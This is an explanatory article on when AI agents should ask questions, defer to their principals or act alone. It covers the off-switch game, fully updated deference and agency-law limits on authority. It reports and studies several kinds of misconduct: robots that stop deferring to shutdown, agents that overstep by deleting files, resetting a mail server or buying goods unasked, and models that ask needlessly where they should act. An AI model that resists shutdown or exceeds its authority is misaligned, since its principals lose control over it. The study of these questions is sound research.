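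On the ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version of REVOIR that aimed for certainty about the user's intention instead of a good answer. They replaced the answer's rating with the logarithm of the probability the system gives to the user's true intention, so a question with no penalty for asking is worth the entropy it removes. With Llama 3.1 8B, this version asked up to 9.1 questions and never scored above 0.54 out of 1, while ordinary REVOIR reached 0.55 with 5.6 questions. The difference in quality is small, so the main benefit of aiming for a good answer was fewer questions.

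Increasing a model's reasoning effort did not have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini as an ordinary agent that reasons before each step. Above the "low" setting for reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other small models behaved similarly. The models seem to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to whatever they have assumed the question means. Larger models may differ.

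Language models simulated the users in these experiments, so the results may exaggerate the need for clarification. People who judged 18 of the answers that the simulated user had rejected would have accepted 10 of them. REVOIR still worked well with a simulated user who ignored a fifth of the questions and gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess."

REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' method also share the weakness of looking only one question ahead. Suppose a traveller's laptop has either a British or an American plug and their flight is to either Britain or the United States, with all four combinations equally likely. An adapter costs $25, and needing one without having it costs $40. With no information, the agent shouldn't buy one, because the chance of needing it is a half and going without therefore costs only $20 on average. Learning just the plug or just the country leaves that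 chance at a half, so each question alone is worth nothing. Learning both is worth $7.50, but an agent that values one question at a time would miss this.

### A menu can be a question

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided asking for clarification on the question about Santa by listing the actors from several versions of the film. Such answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Covering every interpretation works when the user only has to skim a list, but the assistant buying tickets can't do the same, because both would cost $400.

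A list of suggestions can also serve as a question, since the user's choice tells the agent something about their tastes. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, proved that under fairly general conditions, the best set of k recommendations is also the best question that asks a user to choose among k items. Under these conditions, the agent doesn't have to trade off including something the user likes against separating the user's possible tastes.

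Suppose an assistant is choosing a hotel for a manager. There is a 60 percent chance that she mainly wants quiet and a 40 percent chance that she mainly wants to be near the station.

| Hotel | Value if she wants quiet | Value if she wants the station | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garden | $100 | $20 | $68 |
| Park | $90 | $30 | $66 |
| Central | $20 | $90 | $48 |

Garden and Park have the highest averages, but they make a poor menu because both are quiet. If the manager picks the better one for her, that menu is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = $72. A menu of Garden and Central is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = $96, even though Central is the worst single choice. That is $28 more than booking Garden without asking, so the assistant should offer Garden and Central unless choosing would cost the manager more than $28.

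The assistant could instead use each pair as a question and then book any hotel, including one outside the pair. Her answer to "Garden or Central?" shows what she wants and leads to a booking worth $96. "Garden or Park?" would work too if she answers perfectly, because the assistant could then book Central for her. A pair that makes a poor menu can therefore still be a good question, but no question is better than the best menu of the same size.

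In general, a menu is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a set of recommendations, because the agent can always supply the item the user picks. If we replace each item in a question with what the agent would recommend after the user picked it, the new menu is worth at least as much as the question, because it contains everything the agent would have recommended. So no question of size k can beat the best menu of size k.

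A menu has the same value here as in Kreps's theory. The result also holds when the agent has no probabilities and tries to limit its worst possible regret, and when the user makes some kinds of error in choosing. It covers only questions that ask the user to choose among k items, with a lookahead of one question. It doesn't account for the effort of reading the menu, which matters because shoppers at Alibaba responded best to just two products.

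The proof makes good questions easier to find. An agent can start with the item that has the highest average value and keep adding whichever item improves the menu most. In the example, it would start with Garden and then add Central, because Central improves the menu by $28 and Park by $4. This doesn't always find the best menu, but Viappiani and Boutilier show that it comes reasonably close.

When Tran and colleagues' car assistant stops asking questions, it suggests cars grouped by a feature the buyer hasn't mentioned, such as fuel type, with hybrids in one row and electric cars in another. A buyer who has never thought about fuel may find it easier to compare actual cars than to answer a question about it.

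### What only the user can say

Before asking a question, the agent should consider whether the user is the right source for the answer. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 steps in simulated customer service conversations for shops and airlines. They found that 89.1 percent of the missing information concerned facts the agent could look up or check, such as bookings, rules and account records, while 10.9 percent concerned what the user wanted. Customer service depends heavily on records, so the split would probably differ for an agent choosing birthday presents.

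The PROUR system decides whether to ask, look something up or act. Suppose an airline customer wants "a later flight". This could mean later today or another day, and the agent would search different flights in each case, so it should ask. Now suppose the customer clearly wants a refund, but the agent doesn't know whether the fare allows one. Asking the customer what they want won't settle that, so the agent should read the fare rules.

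PROUR makes this distinction with entropy. It generates several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the probabilities pₖ of the possible next actions under each one. If p̄ is the average of these probabilities and H stands for entropy, then

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average H(pₖ)] + average H(pₖ)

The part in brackets measures how much the interpretations differ on what to do, and PROUR asks the user when this is high. The last term measures the uncertainty that remains even if the goal is clear, and PROUR uses it to decide whether to look something up. In the flight example, each interpretation points to one action with certainty, so the full one bit of uncertainty is in the bracketed part. In the refund example, every interpretation is split evenly between refunding and refusing, so the full bit is in the last term.

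Because PROUR compares actions, it doesn't ask about differences in meaning that would lead to the same next step. This makes it closer to the value-of-information rule than are methods for identifying the user's complete goal. But it leaves out the stakes, so doubt between two equally good seats counts as much as doubt between keeping a reservation and cancelling it.

PROUR raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 17.4 to 28.2 percent on a test of retail and airline tasks. A version that could only ask questions reached 25.2 percent, and one that could only look things up reached 22.9 percent. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success rose from 37.1 to 48.2 percent, although most of that gain came without special training for the part that writes the questions.

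Sometimes the user can't settle the matter either. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, distinguish a lack of data about someone from preferences that really vary. Suppose a home assistant has seen a user close the blinds on about half of sunny afternoons. If it has watched only two afternoons, a question could help. If it has watched two hundred and still can't predict what the user will do, they may have no fixed preference, and asking again would only annoy them. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant should then do something easy to reverse, though they haven't tested this proposal.

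They also point out that questions can be general or specific to the moment. The answer to "Do you usually want the blinds closed when the sun reaches your desk?" can guide the assistant for months, while the answer to "Are you working on the screen right now?" helps only today. The value-of-information formula should therefore count every later decision that an answer will improve. If knowing whether a traveller prefers an aisle seat is worth $3 per flight and the interruption costs $5, asking isn't worthwhile for a single flight, but it is for someone who flies twenty times a year, as long as the agent remembers the answer.

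### Early and late questions

Learning which day the user wants to travel doesn't help once the assistant has bought a ticket that can't be changed. In longer tasks, the agent commits itself gradually. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 steps building a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

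They express the loss as an upper limit:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's steps up to time t that depended on the missing information. If C(t) is one half, clarification has at most half of its original value. The formula assumes that the agent can't redo those steps.

Gulati and colleagues removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks, then supplied it partway through in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment measures how much the information helped at each point, not how well the agents asked. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the instructions left out what to produce, and "input" means they left out which data to use.

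| When the agent got the information | Goal, short tool tasks | Input, short tool tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
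| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In the short tool tasks, learning the goal 10 percent of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30 percent most of the benefit was gone. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents can discover some of it by exploring. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should confirm the goal within their first few steps and ask about inputs in the first half of the task.

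The table mostly doesn't support their claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. In code repair, even the latest information was much better than none. In the tool tasks, late information about the goal made almost no difference, and only late information about inputs seemed to do harm. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and some of the variation must be chance, since agents can hardly do better with information 10 percent of the way through a task than with the same information at the start. Code repair may be more forgiving because an agent can rewrite code it got wrong. If so, an agent that finds a gap in its information late in a reversible task should still ask.

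Older models often missed the best moment to ask a question when given the chance. Gulati and colleagues ran three models 100 times each on a set of seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its runs, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11 percent compared with 3 percent), so asking more often didn't guarantee success. But the timing of questions made little difference on these tasks in the main experiment, where agents usually failed even with full instructions.

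A question can also be more disruptive at some times than at others. Horvitz found that people who opened a long email wanted more time to read it before LookOut offered to schedule anything, so LookOut learned to wait a few seconds longer. An agent working overnight needs to ask early instead. A question that takes ten seconds to answer at six in the evening may hold up the work until morning if the agent only thinks of it at midnight, so the agent should look for gaps in its instructions before the user leaves, even if it won't need the answers for hours.

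## When should the agent hand the decision back?

Asking a question works only if the principal can describe what they want, and sometimes they can't. A manager may be unable to list everything that would make a letter to an angry client sound wrong, but she can tell at once when a draft does. Her assistant should show her the draft and let her decide whether to send it.

### Assistance games

Computer scientists study such cases with *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model, a human and a robot both act, and both receive the reward

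R(s, h, r, θ)

Here, s is the current situation, h is the human's action, r is the robot's action, and θ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ.

Because the robot and the human receive the same reward, the robot has no interests that conflict with the human's, and it benefits from learning θ. It can treat anything the human says or does as evidence, including an attempt to stop it. A conventional program pursues the objective its designer wrote down, even if the designer forgot something. Russell warns, in a passage that Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, that an AI system will often push the forgotten thing to an extreme. A travel program with no goal except a low fare might book a trip with three changes of plane and a night in an airport. In an assistance game, the robot treats "find me a cheap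 flight" only as evidence that the traveller cares about price, probably among other things.

The human also has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the most efficient way to do a task isn't always the best way to teach a robot what matters. A cook might taste a sauce more often than necessary so that an apprentice notices the habit.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a small assistance game to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth zero. Similarly, the assistant with the draft letter can send it, throw it away, or show it to the manager.

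Suppose the person knows U and never errs. They allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. A robot that decides alone gets E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, and it picks the larger. The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain has the same form as the gain from learning in the wild land example, because handing the decision to someone who knows U is as good as learning U. Like the gain from learning, it is never negative, and it is zero if the robot already knows whether U is positive.

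For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is better by 4 because the person prevents a loss of 10 with probability 0.4.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, they allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

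0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This equals 2, the value of acting, when e is 0.4. If the person errs more often than that, the outcome is worse than if the robot had simply acted.

The limit on e depends on how sure the robot is. The next table keeps the stakes at +10 and −10 and changes only the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Best the robot can do alone | Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
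| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | Switch off, 0 | 2 | 30% |
| 0.5 | Either, 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | Act, 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | Act, 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.9 | Act, 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.95 | Act, 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

With equal stakes, the robot should defer when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If a bad action would do much more harm than a good one would do good, it can be right to defer even to someone who errs much more often than the robot, because most of that person's errors would only block a good action, while the robot's rare error would be a disaster. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.95, and is worth +10 if good and −100 if bad. Acting is worth 4.5 on average, and deferring is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, where e is the person's error rate, so the robot should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34 percent of the time.

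The value of deferring also depends on what kind of errors the person makes. Someone who approves every proposal without reading it lets through all the bad actions along with the good ones. In the original example, deferring to them is worth 2, the same as acting, and it wastes their time. If they approve all the good actions and 80 percent of the bad ones, deferring is worth 6 − 0.8 × 4 = 2.8. An agent that asks for approval fifty times a day may make a careful principal so careless that asking no longer prevents bad actions.

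### When obedience costs the person something

People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) shows that a robot given a series of such orders can serve the person's preferences better by working them out from all the orders than by following each one literally, but only if it sometimes disobeys.

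Suppose a traveller always prefers the same kind of seat but, in haste, asks for the wrong kind in a fifth of their bookings. An agent that follows each request gets the seat right 80 percent of the time. Suppose another agent keeps a record of the requests and starts with no idea which seat the traveller prefers. Each request multiplies the odds in favour of that kind of seat by four. After eight requests for the aisle followed by one for the window, the odds are more than 16,000 to 1 in favour of the aisle, so this agent ignores the latest request and books the aisle.

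The calculation depends on the preference never changing, but the traveller may want the window this time because a child is coming along. Milli and colleagues found that the advantage of disobeying shrinks when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, or is wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. They suggested that robots should decide for themselves when to obey but lean towards obedience. An agent that books seats can do better by asking, "You usually take the aisle. Do you want the window this time?"

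### When the agent has nothing left to learn

The gain from deferring comes entirely from what the person knows and the robot doesn't. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one consequence the *problem of fully updated deference*. Once a robot has learned everything it can from a person, their decision to stop it gives it no new information. The robot may still be uncertain about U, but waiting for the person won't reduce that uncertainty, so it does whatever has the highest expected value. If it is certain that an action is worth +10, deferring to a person who wrongly stops it one time in ten lowers the expected value to 9.

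This does no harm if the robot is right, since nobody benefits from stopping an action that is good for them. It is dangerous when the robot is confident and wrong. Suppose the robot puts the probability of a good action at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.7, and the person errs 10 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6, so its regret is 2. It ignores the person in just the cases where their objection would have helped.

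Ryan Carey developed this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), where CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. He constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake about the possible preferences removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. If the person's real preference isn't among the possibilities the robot considers, no evidence will lead the robot to it. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on something simpler, such as one small module that engineers can verify, so that it still works when the rest of the design is faulty.

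The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot serving even a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off, because it may have seen something the person hasn't. But an agent in ordinary office work can usually tell the principal what it has seen. A manager may reject a 6 a.m. train because she doesn't know that a strike has cancelled the later ones. Her assistant should mention the strike and let her decide.

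### Doing the work that every answer requires

An agent can keep working while it waits for a decision. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is out of the room. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough and asks about the filling when she returns.

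Suppose the dough takes 30 minutes, filling and baking take another 45, and the person will be back in half an hour. If she is equally likely to want each filling, the robot's plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Pie ready after | Chance of the right filling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess the filling | 75 minutes | 33% |
| Wait for her, then start | 105 minutes | 100% |
| Make the dough, then ask | 75 minutes | 100% |

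Making the dough first is as fast as guessing and as accurate as waiting. A system that must finish learning the person's preferences before it starts work can't do this. In an assistance game, the robot can plan its early steps around a question it will ask later. Shah and colleagues claim this as one of the advantages of the approach.

Making the dough early is safe only if the person certainly wants a pie. If there is a 10 percent chance that she has changed her mind and the ingredients cost $3, starting early wastes 30 cents on average, which is still worth it to save half an hour. Similarly, an assistant arranging a trip can compare fares, check the visa rules and fill in the passport details, then wait to pay until the principal has approved the dates.

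### Which decisions should the principal hand over?

The off-switch game is about one proposed action, but a principal usually has to settle in advance which decisions the agent may make alone. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) base this choice on how closely the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems open to it. An agent should hand back the decisions that a well-informed principal wouldn't have given it.

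The strictest standard is a willingness to let the agent make any decision at all. If the agent shares the principal's values, this requires what philosophers call *total trust*:

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

Here X can be any quantity, and E is the principal's own expectation. If the principal learns that the agent expects a house to sell for at least $300,000, the principal must then expect at least $300,000 too, and the same must hold for every other quantity and threshold.

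If the agent's values might differ from the principal's, the standard is even harder to meet. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that the agent and principal must be almost perfectly aligned. Whenever a principal who knew the agent's beliefs and values would strictly prefer one action to another, the agent must prefer it too. One disagreement is enough to fail the standard, because "any decision" includes a choice between exactly those two actions.

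A principal who hands over only some decisions can accept much more disagreement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain and will have to accept or reject a bet that pays $1 if it rains, but doesn't yet know the bet's price. Their agent is a timid forecaster, who puts the chance of rain at 60 percent when it is going to rain and 40 percent when it isn't. Letting the forecaster decide is never worse than deciding alone, and it is better at prices between 40 and 60 cents. The two would still disagree about some other bets. At 90 cents, the forecaster rejects the bet even when rain is coming, while a principal who knew the forecaster's habits would infer rain from the 60 percent forecast and accept.

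In other examples, Alice can open a box or leave it shut, and can let Bob decide for her. The first box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 dollars. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts by looking into another box. His own payoff, however, is sometimes $4 higher than Alice's and sometimes $3 lower, with equal probability. The second box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and Bob can again rule out one wrong amount. This time he judges each amount by its square root, so he counts a loss of 400 as −20 and a gain of 225 as 15. He therefore takes the large loss too lightly. Alice's average results, before any fee to Bob, are:

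| Who decides | First box | Second box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | $2.00 | $0 |
| Bob, if he had Alice's values | $2.33 | $29.17 |
| Bob, with his own values | $1.92 | $22.92 |

With the first box, Bob's extra information is worth 33 cents and his different values cost 42 cents, so Alice should decide for herself. With the second box, his information is worth far more than his different values cost. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should let him decide about the second box even for a fee of $50. They base this on scoring correct decisions against mistakes, but the average payoffs don't justify a $50 fee, because looking into the other box can't be worth more than $29.17 to her. Their broader point would hold with a fee of $10.

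An agent's reach, meaning the options it can get, can matter as much as its information. Suppose Alice can get only three boxes and averages 67 cents if she opens only those worth opening. Bob can get the same three and two better ones, and he averages $1.90. Alice gains by sending Bob even if he knows no more than she does. Greater reach can also do harm, for instance if an AI agent can manipulate people in ways that its principal could not.

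These results assume that both sides consistently maximise expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge AI models may not do. The distinction between delegating some decisions and delegating all of them is still useful. For example, a principal can sensibly let an agent choose flights, because it can compare hundreds of fares, but keep the choice of which clients to visit.

### What the agent has authority to do

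A high expected value doesn't always justify a decision. Suppose an assistant finds a buyer who will pay $12,000 for the manager's car, which is worth $8,000 to her. Selling it would benefit her, but the assistant has no right to sell it. In law, an agent's permission to act for a principal is called *authority*.

American courts often rely on a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agents have actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act as they do. They must stay within that authority and follow lawful instructions. Authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe at the time, so a good result doesn't make an unauthorised act authorised.

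Nobody can spell out every step of a task, so an agent also has *implied authority* to perform acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense but may not sell anyone's house. Implied authority can be narrower than it looks. In a 2018 case, a lawyer who handled a client's taxes and estate signed a hospital admission form that included an agreement to arbitrate disputes. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign away the client's right to a trial.

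When an instruction is unclear, the agent should follow any meaning it knows the principal intended. Otherwise, it should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. Kolt cites legal scholars who recognise a duty to go back and ask in some circumstances, but also notes that asking burdens the principal and can defeat the purpose of having an agent. Principals may also leave instructions vague on purpose because they trust the agent's judgement. The law has no counterpart to the formula 6 − 10e for deciding when a doubt is serious enough to require asking.

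Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. that has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss says "It's urgent" and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant can send it by FedEx for $150, UPS for $100 or the postal service for $75, and chooses FedEx. That choice was probably within the assistant's implied authority, because the boss stressed urgency and set no price limit. If the assistant paid out of their own pocket, the boss would have to reimburse them.

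*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) considers an agent with a spending limit of $100 who spends $150. If the extra spending was outside the agent's authority, the agent has to pay the $50 difference. This could hold even if late delivery would have cost the principal thousands. An agent who thinks the limit is a mistake should therefore tell the principal and let them raise it.

Authority can also end before anyone withdraws it. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If an assistant hears that the organisers have cancelled the conference, they shouldn't buy the ticket, even though the manager hasn't withdrawn the instruction to buy it.

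An agent's unauthorized act can be hard to undo because other people may rely on it. If a principal's conduct has led a hotel to reasonably believe that an assistant may book rooms, the assistant's booking can bind the principal even if the principal had privately forbidden it. The law calls this *apparent authority*.

Handing a decision back also does little good if the agent hides the relevant facts. An agent with a conflict of interest needs the principal's consent, and under the Restatement, that consent counts only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed what would affect the principal's judgement. An assistant who earns a commission from one hotel can't get valid consent by asking "Shall I book the Garden?" without mentioning the commission.

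### Can these duties apply to AI agents?

These rules assume an agent that fears lawsuits and losing its reputation. Desai and Riedl would not apply them directly to software, which has no money or freedom to lose. They treat agency law as a list of harms that developers should prevent, partly through training and partly through technical limits on what an agent can access.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience all require an agent that recognises the limits of its knowledge and consults the principal when unsure. They cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which an AI agent recognised that it should consult its owner before granting another person's request about files, then granted it anyway. A different agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. These cases show what can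 go wrong with deployed agents, but not how often it does.

An agent can also hand the decision to the wrong person, and asking for confirmation doesn't protect the owner if the agent accepts it from an impostor. In another case from the same study, someone gained administrator access by copying the owner's display name in a new chat channel.

It may be unclear who the principal is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of February 2025 ranked the deploying company's instructions above the user's. In one example, a shop's assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and describes the shop's own products instead. Desai and Riedl point out that such an assistant would legally be the shop's agent, not the customer's. A shopper who asks it to "pick whichever is best for me" is letting the seller's agent choose.

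### The developers' written rules

Besides discouraging needless questions, Anthropic and OpenAI have rules for longer tasks, which differ more in emphasis than in substance.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time, and that Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as sending a question while it continues with other work, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. Anthropic also tells Claude to take special care with destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. If Claude can't do a task within the limits it was given, it should report this rather than look for a way around them.

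OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* puts more weight on agreement in advance. The user and the model should agree on which goals the model may pursue, which side effects and expenses are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. They should also set a time limit, after which the model stops work unless someone renews the agreement. Within those limits, the model should keep its actions reversible where it can, for example by saving a backup before it edits a file.

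| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear request | Ask if the ambiguity is genuine | Ask if it matters, otherwise state the assumption and go ahead |
| Long task | Keep working while a question waits for an answer | Work within an agreed scope and time limit |
| Irreversible action | Consider pausing just before a destructive step | Keep expected irreversible costs low and get approval where the scope requires it |

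Desai and Riedl distinguish clarification, when the agent asks about the scope of its authority at the start, from confirmation, when it checks just before acting. Clarification suits doubts that the agent can foresee, and confirmation catches the rest. Confirmation also lets the principal see the actual price and dates before approving them, but the principal has to be available at that moment.

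A rule that tells an agent when to ask can fail if its trigger is vague. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that its Operator agent would always ask before a significant or irreversible action. When a *Washington Post* reporter tried it soon afterwards, it spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including delivery, without asking him. He learned of the purchase from his credit card company. A dollar limit would have made it clearer whether the purchase was significant.

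Both companies also have a rule about their models being stopped. OpenAI says its models should not pursue self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and says this priority should not depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement. This fixed rule addresses the problem of fully updated deference, because a model that becomes certain it is right still has to let people stop it.

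A fixed rule for handing the decision back gives worse results when the model is right. In the off-switch example with equal stakes, suppose the robot is 95 percent sure an action is good and the person errs 10 percent of the time. Leaving the decision to the person lowers the average payoff by 0.5 if the robot's confidence is accurate, but raises it by 2 if the true probability is only 70 percent. The fixed rule is therefore better on average if the robot is overconfident to that degree in more than a fifth of such cases.

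## How can an agent's choice among these moves be measured?

A fixed rule for handing decisions back does more good than harm only if the agent would often choose badly without it. To measure how often it would, a developer needs tests whose graders already know the best move.

### Why success rates and question counts mislead

A test needs both complete and incomplete requests to distinguish good judgement from habit. If a developer removes a necessary detail from each of 100 requests, an agent that always asks a question will score 100 percent. If all 100 requests are complete, an agent that never asks will also score 100 percent.

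Even on a mixed test, the success rate doesn't show how much questioning the user went through. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ambiguous questions and let them ask a simulated user for clarification. K2-Think V2 and GPT-4.1 identified the right meaning at similar rates, in 74 and 79 percent of conversations, but K2-Think V2 averaged about four rounds of questions and GPT-4.1 about one.

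Counting an agent's questions isn't enough to measure how well it chooses, because a count treats useful and useless questions alike. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared agents in simulated customer service for a phone company. GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

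### Pairs of nearly identical tasks

Li and colleagues, who devised the apartment example, use logic to determine the right move. For each preference the user might have, they list the acceptable actions. If some action is on every list, the agent should take it. If every list has at least one action but no action is on all of them, the agent should ask. If the request is impossible whatever the user prefers, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

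Suppose an agent is choosing a flat for a user and doesn't know whether the user wants a garden or a balcony. Flats A and B are equally good if the user wants a garden, and B and C are equally good if the user wants a balcony. The agent should choose B without asking. If someone else rents B, the agent has to ask. If the user's budget is below every rent, asking about gardens won't help, and the agent should suggest a higher budget.

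The 4,320 tasks come in matched pairs. Both tasks in a pair leave the same kind of information unspecified, but the agent should act in one and intervene in the other. Three pairs form a group of six tasks, covering an unknown preference, an unstated aim for a group of people, and the constraints. An agent that always acts gets half the decisions right but never gets both tasks in a pair right.

| Measure | Agent that always acts | GPT-6 Astra |
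| --- | --- | --- |
| Single decisions right | 50% | 92.6% |
| Pairs with both decisions right | 0% | 85.6% |
| Groups with all six decisions right | 0% | 65.0% |

Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's errors came on tasks where it should have acted. It got 14 percent of those tasks wrong, compared with less than 1 percent of the tasks that called for a question or a change. Most of Claude Sonnet 5's errors, 468 of 551, also came on tasks where it should have acted.

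Some of this may be due to poor calculation rather than excessive caution. To determine that a missing preference doesn't matter, a model has to solve the problem under each possible preference and compare the answers. The models did worse at dividing objects among people and matching people with each other than at scheduling meetings or choosing flats.

The rule also leaves out probabilities and stakes. In the ticket example, no ticket is best for both days, because the changeable ticket costs $40 more than the right fixed one. Under the rule, the assistant would ask even if it were 99 percent sure of Thursday, although the answer would then be worth only $3. These tasks can test whether a model notices that uncertainty affects the choice, but not whether it can tell when a question is worth asking.

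### Clearer instructions changed the decisions

Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 2,160 of the tasks with three sets of instructions, keeping the facts of each task the same. One set spelled out exactly what the answer should contain. Another also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Instructions | Decisions right | Pairs right | Decision and details right |
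| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 92.6% | 85.7% | 50.8% |
| Exact contents of the answer | 94.6% | 89.2% | 94.4% |
| Exact contents and evidence | 97.6% | 95.2% | 97.5% |

The figures in the last column rose so much partly because the original instructions were unclear. In the main test, GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 impossible requests, but none of its answers passed the full check because it never put the resulting action in the field that the checker read.

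The changes in the first two columns are more surprising, since better formatting shouldn't affect whether a model decides to ask. One explanation is that making a model write down the best action under each preference makes it obvious when the same action appears twice. In a separate set of 540 pairs, matched so that superficial clues couldn't give away the answer, clearer instructions raised the share of pairs GPT-6 Astra got right from 76.7 to 98.3 percent. A tester should therefore try several wordings before attributing a low score to poor judgement.

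### Agents that press on

Agents that operate a computer have shown the opposite fault. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop. In one task, the user asks the agent to run the script in the current folder that will tidy it up, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without opening it, and that script deleted all the files.

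Thirty of the tasks were ambiguous in this way. On average, the models set out to act on an unsafe assumption in 74.0 percent of them and completed the action in 42.6 percent. In the other 60 tasks, the agent came across harmful material while working or had a contradictory or impossible goal. Across all 90, the models pressed on blindly in 80.8 percent.

These figures don't show how often agents do this in ordinary work, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour. The models are also old, dating from 2025 or earlier. And the test is one-sided, since an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score.

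Differences between the tests probably explain much of why agents ask too much in one and too little in the other. Li and colleagues' prompts list asking among the permitted answers and make clear that something is missing. In the desktop test, the agent has to discover the danger by opening a file. It acts through mouse and keyboard inputs and has no separate action for asking the user.

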